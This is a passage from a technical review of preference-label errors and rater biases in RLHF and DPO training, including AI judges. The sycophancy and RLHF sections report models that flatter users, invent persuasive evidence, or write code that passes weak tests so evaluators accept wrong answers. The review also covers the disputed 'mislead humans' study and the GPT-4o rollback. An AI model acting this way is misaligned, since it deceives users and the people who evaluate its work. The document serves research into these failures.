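As its formula suggests, cDPO was no better than DPO. The last three methods were clearly better than both, but the order among them is less certain. With Llama trained on the Reddit summaries and 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO scored 82.9% and UDPO 77.2%. With a larger Llama model trained on UltraFeedback and no added flips, Dr. DPO scored 65.8%, barely above DPO's 65.4%, while UDPO reached 74.3%. Some results also vary by a few points for no obvious reason. For example, IPO's win rate with Llama on the helpfulness data rose from 85.6% to 89.3% when 20% of the labels were flipped.

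The robust methods beat DPO by 7 to 10 points even with no added flips. Wang and colleagues point out that the original data already contain wrong labels, and take the gain as evidence that their method corrects them. But IPO, which doesn't model flips, also beat DPO by about 5 points. Some of the advantage may come from limiting how far training widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not the labels are right.

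In one experiment, each reward model picked the best of 20 responses. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered the standard reward model's win rate by 10 to 20 points. Only the order of the scores matters for this task, and with unlimited data random flips should not have changed that order. With a finite dataset, then, random errors shrink the gaps between scores and also put some responses in the wrong order.

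### Where the corrections fail

All these tests flipped labels at random. The table compares what each method would learn from the polite and rude replies with unlimited data and e set to 0.2. The true gap is 1.39 in both columns.

| Method | Gap learned with 20% random flips | Gap learned with shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.75 | −0.61 |
| cDPO | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| rDPO and UDPO | 1.39 | −1.09 |
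| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.51 | −1.23 |

When raters share a bias, the methods that did best against random flips make the error worse. The formula behind rDPO and UDPO assumes that every pair has the same flip rate and that this rate is below one half. Here 65% of the labels on the pair favour the wrong reply, and 35% correctly favour the polite one. The correction treats about 15 of those 35 percentage points as accidental flips. Dr. DPO makes a similar mistake once the model has learned the bias, because the model then gives the correct labels a low probability.

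Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair instead of assuming one rate for all of them. It bases the estimate on features that include the responses' average length and the difference in their lengths. This suits errors that become more common when responses are long and tiring to read, but not errors caused by a preference for longer responses. FA-DPO uses only the size of the length difference, so its estimated flip rate is the same whether the longer response is better or worse, whereas a length bias produces wrong labels mainly when the longer response is worse.

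The corrections can also treat real disagreement as error. Suppose no labels flip, but one rater in five sincerely prefers the rude reply. With e = 0.2, rDPO and UDPO treat the polite one as everyone's preference, since (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm with UDPO, but their proof assumes that the better response would always win if labels were clean, which rules out such disagreement.

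*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) is one of the few papers to test these methods on biased data. It proposes training the language model to match the scores of a separate reward model. This performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased datasets and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased ones, especially in a more conservative version with an additional KL penalty. IPO was itself designed to be more robust than DPO, so robustness to one kind of error doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

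### The quality of the chosen response

A correct label may do little to improve a language model if both responses are poor. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the quality of each response matters. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank the responses as best, high, medium, low or worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations of these ranks.

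The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length. The starting model scored 12.7.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added only 2.9. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses the same and nearly doubled the average quality gap between them and the rejected ones, which raised the score only from 31.6 to 33.0.

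Their theory helps to explain the result. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

trained probability ∝ starting probability × (probability among chosen / probability among rejected)^(1/β)

Training does not directly raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. If the rejected responses come from the model itself, DPO becomes very similar to simply imitating the chosen ones. In a test of this setting, imitation alone scored 35.8 and DPO scored 37.6.

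These findings suggest that the damage from a flipped label depends on the pair. Swapping two good answers still leaves a good answer as "chosen", while swapping the best and worst answers trains the model to imitate the worst. But Pan and colleagues did not test flips, and they measured quality with a reward model's score, so any bias in that model would also affect which responses counted as "best".

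### Wrong labels in open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, looked for doubtful labels in five open DPO datasets. They scored both responses in every pair with the reward model FsfairX, then checked whether the chosen one scored higher. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response is a program with deliberately inserted bugs.

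FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels does not show that 20–30% are wrong. If it were right on 85% of pairs and its mistakes were independent of those in the labels, 75% agreement would mean that about 14% of the labels were wrong. If it were right on 80%, about 8% would be wrong.

Many of the disputed pairs may also have no clearly better response. Djuhera and colleagues note that some pairs are nearly identical, and that UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Lin and colleagues found that disagreement is concentrated in such close pairs. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest reward gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

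The disagreement rate could also understate the share of wrong labels. FsfairX was trained on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets it was used to check, and TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. If the same irrelevant features bias both the labels and the reward model, the two will agree on the wrong response, and the label will be counted as correct. Djuhera and colleagues also tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and found similar distributions of reward gaps. But this doesn't show that the two models disagreed with the same labels, or that those labels were wrong.

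#### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used these scores to build a dataset, UltraMix, from all five. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate the quality and difficulty of each prompt. They kept a pair if its prompt was rated good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX gave the chosen response a fairly high score that was also above the rejected one's. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 pairs.

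Training on these pairs gave slightly better average results than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but worse results on programming and on following precise instructions. The researchers therefore added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning for which they accepted lower-quality prompts. The final dataset, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Across 14 benchmarks, one Llama model averaged 56.0 when trained on UltraMix and 54.0 when trained on TuluDPO, while a Qwen model averaged 62.1 with UltraMix and 59.6 with TuluDPO. UltraMix also gave the best average for each of the other six models tested.

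Removing wrong labels probably accounts for only part of this gain, because the recipe also selected better prompts and better chosen responses, and changed the mix of tasks. A test on the newer HelpSteer3 data comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. Keeping only the pairs that FsfairX ranked in the recorded order raised the average score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. But Lin and colleagues found that reward models trained on pairs with large gaps did better, so the value of filtering by reward gap seems to depend on the data and the test.

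Most of the 14 benchmarks have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, so they wouldn't show whether filtering had strengthened a preference for long or confident prose. If FsfairX had the length bias in the earlier example, it would score the long, rude reply higher. The filter would then keep the 65% of labels that favour that reply and discard the 35% that are correct.

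## Biases of human raters and the behaviour they train

The length bias in the example of the polite and rude replies was hypothetical. Real raters choose longer answers somewhat more often, but longer answers also tend to contain more information. Counting choices therefore can't show that raters like length for its own sake. The same problem applies to lists, confident prose and agreement with the user.

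### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Suppose raters care only about correct facts, and each extra correct fact adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing a response. If the longer response in every pair has two more correct facts, raters will choose it σ(1) = 73% of the time, even though length has no effect on them. To show that a preference for length is a bias, a researcher has to compare responses that differ in length but are equal on everything the rater was supposed to judge. Other incidental features, such as tone and formatting, also have to stay the same, or the researcher can't tell whether length caused the choice.

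Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate the effect of single features on raters' choices by rewriting responses. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. Because rewriting can change other things too, they then had the model rewrite each new version without the feature. Three people compared each pair of rewrites, and the study used the majority choice.

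Rewriting an answer to change only one feature works better for some features than others. In one example, a sentence naming three benefits of exercise becomes a numbered list of the same three benefits. But the lengthened version of another answer adds that people should exercise for 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. A rater who prefers the longer version may simply want that information.

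Whether a preference is a bias also depends on what the rater was asked. A rater who is asked which response they like better can choose a list without being wrong, but a rater who is asked which is more accurate makes a mistake by choosing a list over a paragraph with the same facts.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how a length bias in the labels carries over to the trained model. They used RLHF to train the now-obsolete Llama-7B on three datasets. Only WebGPT had labels from raters. The labels in Stack came from upvotes on technical questions, and those in RLCD from prompting a model to write one good and one bad reply. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

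| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer response was "chosen" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
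| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped responses of similar length and measured how much training raised the reward within each group. On WebGPT, responses of a given length scored about the same after training as before, and the model had just learned to write longer ones.

WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores depended heavily on length. Its predictions were close to even for most pairs, and the confident ones, including those that were wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. A weak tendency in the labels can therefore largely determine the scores if it is easier to learn than the other patterns there.

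In the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model about as often as they preferred models trained with a learned reward to it. The judges may favour length, but that can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, answers from the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

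Changing the preference data can change the trained model's behaviour. Removing pairs from Stack until length no longer predicted the label cut the model's average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and AI judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. The same step had much less effect on RLCD, where the correlation between reward and length fell only to 0.62.

There is less evidence that people prefer longer answers when the content is the same. Averaged over the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the feature (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). Zhang and colleagues also found that length was the most common source of disagreement between raters. The long answers of trained models may therefore result as much from what is easy for reward models to learn as from what raters want.

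### Formatting

People seem to prefer lists even when the content is the same. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. That implies that people also chose the structured version in most pairs, probably about three-quarters.

The reward models' training data showed a milder preference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Even a reward model that has learned this preference exactly will always score the list slightly higher when two responses are otherwise identical, so the difference between 65.5% and 89.5% doesn't by itself show that the reward models exaggerated the preference.

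Training the language model on those scores exaggerates the preference. A preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score gap of 0.64. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but *From Lists to Emojis*, a 2025 paper that Bharadwaj and colleagues cite, found that alignment training easily amplifies preferences for lists, emojis and similar markers.

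Movva and colleagues held length constant and still found that formatting had strong effects. On LMArena, responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Participants there also differed more on this feature than on any other. An estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and a model trained on a single score would write lists for them too.

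### Assertive tone

A rater's preference for confident prose is clearly an error when it affects fact-checking. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

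Crowdworkers missed many factual errors. They missed more in assertive outputs than in ordinary ones, and fewer in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The two tones therefore differed in content. But Hosking and colleagues compared perceived errors with actual errors within each tone, so this difference can't easily explain why crowdworkers trusted the assertive outputs more. A bigger weakness is that they designed the experiment and also made the labels used to identify actual errors. They acknowledge that these labels weren't strictly unbiased.

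In another of their experiments, crowdworkers sometimes saw a response that a model had written for a different request. They correctly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters may form a general impression of a response that affects their other judgements of it, so tone could affect how factual they think it is. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, although better answers may also sound more assertive.

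The evidence that training increases assertiveness is weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Cohere had tuned Command 52B on preference scores, but without RLHF. The models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

More recently, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (HH-RLHF). Asking a clarifying question instead of giving direct advice also lowered it. They cite earlier work which found that training on this dataset makes models overconfident. Raters don't always reward certainty, though. Unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher on Reddit, but definitive opinions had one 8 points lower in PRISM, where conversations are often controversial.

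### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts don't justify it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. When a user questioned its answers, for example, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) tested whether preference data contributes to sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. A model using all the features together predicted the raters' choices correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about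 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

In another test, crowdworkers saw a user state one of 266 misconceptions. They chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a convincing one that agreed. They usually chose the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

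These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. When they chose the sycophantic reply, it had probably persuaded them, so their choice is weak evidence on whether people enjoy hearing that they are right. The comparison also favoured the sycophantic replies, because Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, in order to imitate a capable and persuasive model.

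#### When agreement is appropriate

Raters who prefer agreeable responses aren't necessarily favouring sycophancy, because the user may be right. To separate sycophancy from warranted agreement, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to identify users' claims in three preference datasets, assess whether each claim was valid, and score how far each response agreed with it. On test items, the grader matched human labels about 92% of the time.

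The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Overall gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
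| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, this preference was stronger when the user had made a valid factual claim than an invalid moral one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because raters teach them to.

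LMArena is the exception, as its voters favoured agreement most strongly when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, such as who was to blame in a quarrel. These voters were ordinary users of the site, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to imagine that the requests were their own. People may be more willing to reward flattery when it is aimed at them. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and the comparison doesn't control for length or quality.

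The effect of high stakes also varied by dataset. On LMArena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5).

Flattery didn't seem to help when the content of the answers was more similar. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people flattering and neutral versions of the same answer, and people chose the flattering one only about half the time.

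#### From weak preferences to sycophantic models

A weak preference in the labels can still train sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will be right to reward agreement, but the reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

Direct evidence on whether preference training makes models more sycophantic is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Picking from more responses made the chosen answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

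The reward model also left in sycophancy that a better one would have removed. When the conversation it scored included an added request for truthful answers, it consistently selected less sycophantic responses.

### Finding features without choosing them first

All these studies began with a feature that the researchers already suspected. Movva and colleagues instead used a three-step method to identify features from the data.

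First, an embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ, but not in a form a person can read. The sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from only 32 features, with about four active for any one pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring contrast. A positive value means the first response has more of the feature, and a negative value means the second does.

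The second step gives each feature a name. A language model describes what separates the responses in five pairs where the feature is strong, for example "uses emojis". Using only this description, another model then picks the response that fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these choices correlate reliably with the feature's values.

The third step tests whether the feature predicts the label:

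P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

They fit this formula separately for each feature and convert β into a change in win rate at a given length. The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer could check how responses differ before paying raters to compare them.

Predicting the labels from the features achieved, on average, about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Participants had explained their choices in writing for some Community Alignment pairs. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

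A feature that predicts choices may not cause them, because the formula controls only for length. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since about three-quarters of the participants placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

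Style preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured informal language by 7 points, while PRISM's participants disliked an informal tone more than any other feature. Community Alignment's participants showed a 12-point preference for optimistic answers that left out criticism, whereas Reddit users preferred a critical stance.

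#### Votes against refusals

The penalty for refusing, described earlier, was the strongest effect on LMArena. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one response had typically refused a harmful request correctly, while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, which came from LMArena releases that held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. They trained a small reward model on the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. Without swaps, the model scored 8.9% on safety, which means it favoured unsafe answers. With 1,000 swaps, it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not fall measurably.

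The reward model still failed more than half of the safety test, which makes it a poor guide to safety, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. The voters probably did prefer the answers they chose, so the swaps replaced their standard with a developer's rather than correcting mistakes in the usual sense. With the labels swapped, public rankings would also change: 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

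### Convincing raters of wrong answers

If raters reward confident errors, training might make a model better at producing errors that raters don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

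The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one trained on LMArena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| | Questions, LMArena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
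|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval after RLHF | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

The models' answers barely became more correct. Their arguments became more consistent and cited invented evidence, including statistics, that readers found convincing. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not simply put in less effort.

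#### A dispute about the experiment

The result became a standard example of how RLHF can go wrong, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the study's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the software cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, which left little to reward except persuasive writing.

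Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the LMArena reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. That pattern therefore seems fragile, and the shortened passages alone may not have caused it.

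They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. The programming result may have a similar problem. The software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could itself favour dense, unreadable code.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that developers with limited computing power often shorten their inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

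That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a study of what happens when raters can't check an answer, but a weaker defence of the paper's claim to have used standard training, because the paper didn't mention either limitation. People accepted many more wrong answers after training, so the human results are still informative. But they don't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

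### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

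The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of preference. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

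The account leaves the cause uncertain. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, may each have contributed. It doesn't say how much weight the thumbs data had, or report results from training the model without them. It says that stored information about users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

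The thumbs data also differ from the preference pairs in most of the research because each rating applies to a single response and comes from a user who chose to click, often after asking for advice about their own life. Chandna and colleagues see an important difference between training on users' feedback and training on paid annotators' judgements. The preference data only partly fit that distinction. Overall, LMArena's users favoured agreement no more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but they favoured it much more when the claim was an invalid one about morality or relationships. The two groups also judged different responses, so this isn't a direct comparison of users with paid annotators.

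### Length and warmth as real quality

Many people would object to calling these preferences biases. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal, because longer answers can be more informative. Someone who has just lost a job may reasonably want sympathy before advice. The gap in favour of agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so training a model to avoid agreement could make the model worse.

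Raters often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, but that doesn't justify everything a model learns from their labels. A rater may choose a longer answer because it contains an extra fact, and the reward model may then give the same credit to extra words that add no facts. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from length.

Ibrahim and others, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, similarly found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. After the rollback, OpenAI also acknowledged that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects, and that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

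A developer can often find out what raters are rewarding by changing one feature of an answer at a time. If raters prefer a long answer to a short one, the developer can show them a third version that gives all the facts of the long answer in fewer words. Raters who want information should like it about as much as the long answer, while those who judge by length should still choose the long one. To test the effect of warmth, the developer can add the same sympathetic opening to a correct answer and an incorrect one. If raters told to judge accuracy then accept the incorrect answer more often, the warmth is making them miss errors, even if users enjoy it.

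## Labels given by AI judges

Developers often have a language model, known as an AI judge, label preference pairs in place of people, mainly because it costs less. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. A judge also doesn't tire, and it can apply the same instructions to every pair. But if it misreads those instructions, its errors will tend to be biased in the same direction.

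### From a written criterion to a label

The developer first writes a criterion, which may be a single question such as "Which reply is more helpful?" or a longer list of principles. The judge then receives a prompt containing this criterion, the user's request and two responses numbered 1 and 2. The judge can write out a verdict, but Lee and colleagues took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. Unlike a bare verdict, a probability distinguishes a clear win from a near-tie.

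Some AI judges favour the response shown first, and others favour the one shown second. Lee and colleagues therefore asked the judge about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the two probabilities. If a judge gives the polite reply from the earlier example a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is 0.7.

A reward model can train on this number directly. If q is the judge's probability for response A,

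loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the score gap is log[q / (1 − q)], which is 0.85 for q = 0.7. This is the cDPO loss with a separate error rate for each pair. For ordinary DPO, the developer marks the response with the higher probability as "chosen" and then trains as with human labels.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic pioneered training on labels from AI judges. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

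In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to these principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewrites. The new model then wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a judge used a randomly chosen principle to compare them. The researchers combined the judge's labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both, so human raters still determined what counted as helpful.

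Probabilities worked much better as labels than verdicts alone. However, when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually chose one answer decisively, and its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With that limit, the target score gap between two responses is at most 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 99%.

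Crowdworkers who compared the finished models in conversation found that, at a given level of helpfulness, those trained on AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. But the AI judge and the human labellers had been asked different questions. The human labellers had been asked only about harm, and they had often rewarded evasive replies. The crowdworkers who tested the finished models were told to prefer, among harmless replies, one that explained its objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the wording of the principles and not from the judge. Even so, a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes, while changing the question for human raters means collecting new labels.

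Too much training on the AI labels also made the models overly harsh or led them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this.

### A direct comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels more directly, using Google's now-obsolete PaLM 2 models. They trained the same small model in the same way on each kind of label, and people judged the results.

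| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences were not statistically significant for summaries or helpful dialogue. In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue.

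With the best prompts, the judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the 73–77% rate at which human raters agreed with each other on summaries. That comparison is biased in the judge's favour, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident.

Agreement with human labels also poorly predicted the quality of the trained model. The AI labels contradicted the human labels on more than a quarter of the harmlessness pairs, yet training on the AI labels produced a more harmless model than training on the human ones. When the researchers replaced the summary judge with one no larger than the model being trained, agreement with human labels fell to 63%, but the trained model still beat the starting model 68% of the time.

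This small judge also scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without preference pairs or a reward model. The win rate rose to 74%. One possible reason is that a reward model becomes outdated as the language model's responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on.

### What judges do in 2026

According to Lambert, AI feedback began with pairwise labels and has since spread to evaluation and rubric-based rewards. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another scores each response against it separately. Both models learn from ordinary preference pairs. Training rewards the judge for scoring the chosen response above the rejected one, and the rubric writer for producing a rubric that leads the judge to do so. Preference labels therefore still determine which response should score higher, even though the judge never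 compares two responses.

Other systems still have the judge compare texts in pairs. For *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for creative writing that drafts principles for assessing each pair of texts, criticises both and then scores them. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares each new text from the language model with another that the model has just written for the same request. The judge's biases then affect the language model without a reward model in between.

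### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A thousand human raters will misread an instruction in different ways, so some of their errors will cancel out, but a single AI judge may repeat the same misreading across a hundred thousand labels. Asking the judge the same questions again or counting cycles in its preferences would not reveal the error, just as these checks would not reveal the errors of a human rater who is consistently wrong.

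A panel of several judges may not help much either, because different models make the same mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch in which AI systems, including JEV, the commercial system discussed earlier, graded responses against rubrics. On the errors JEV made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer in about 96% of their verdicts.

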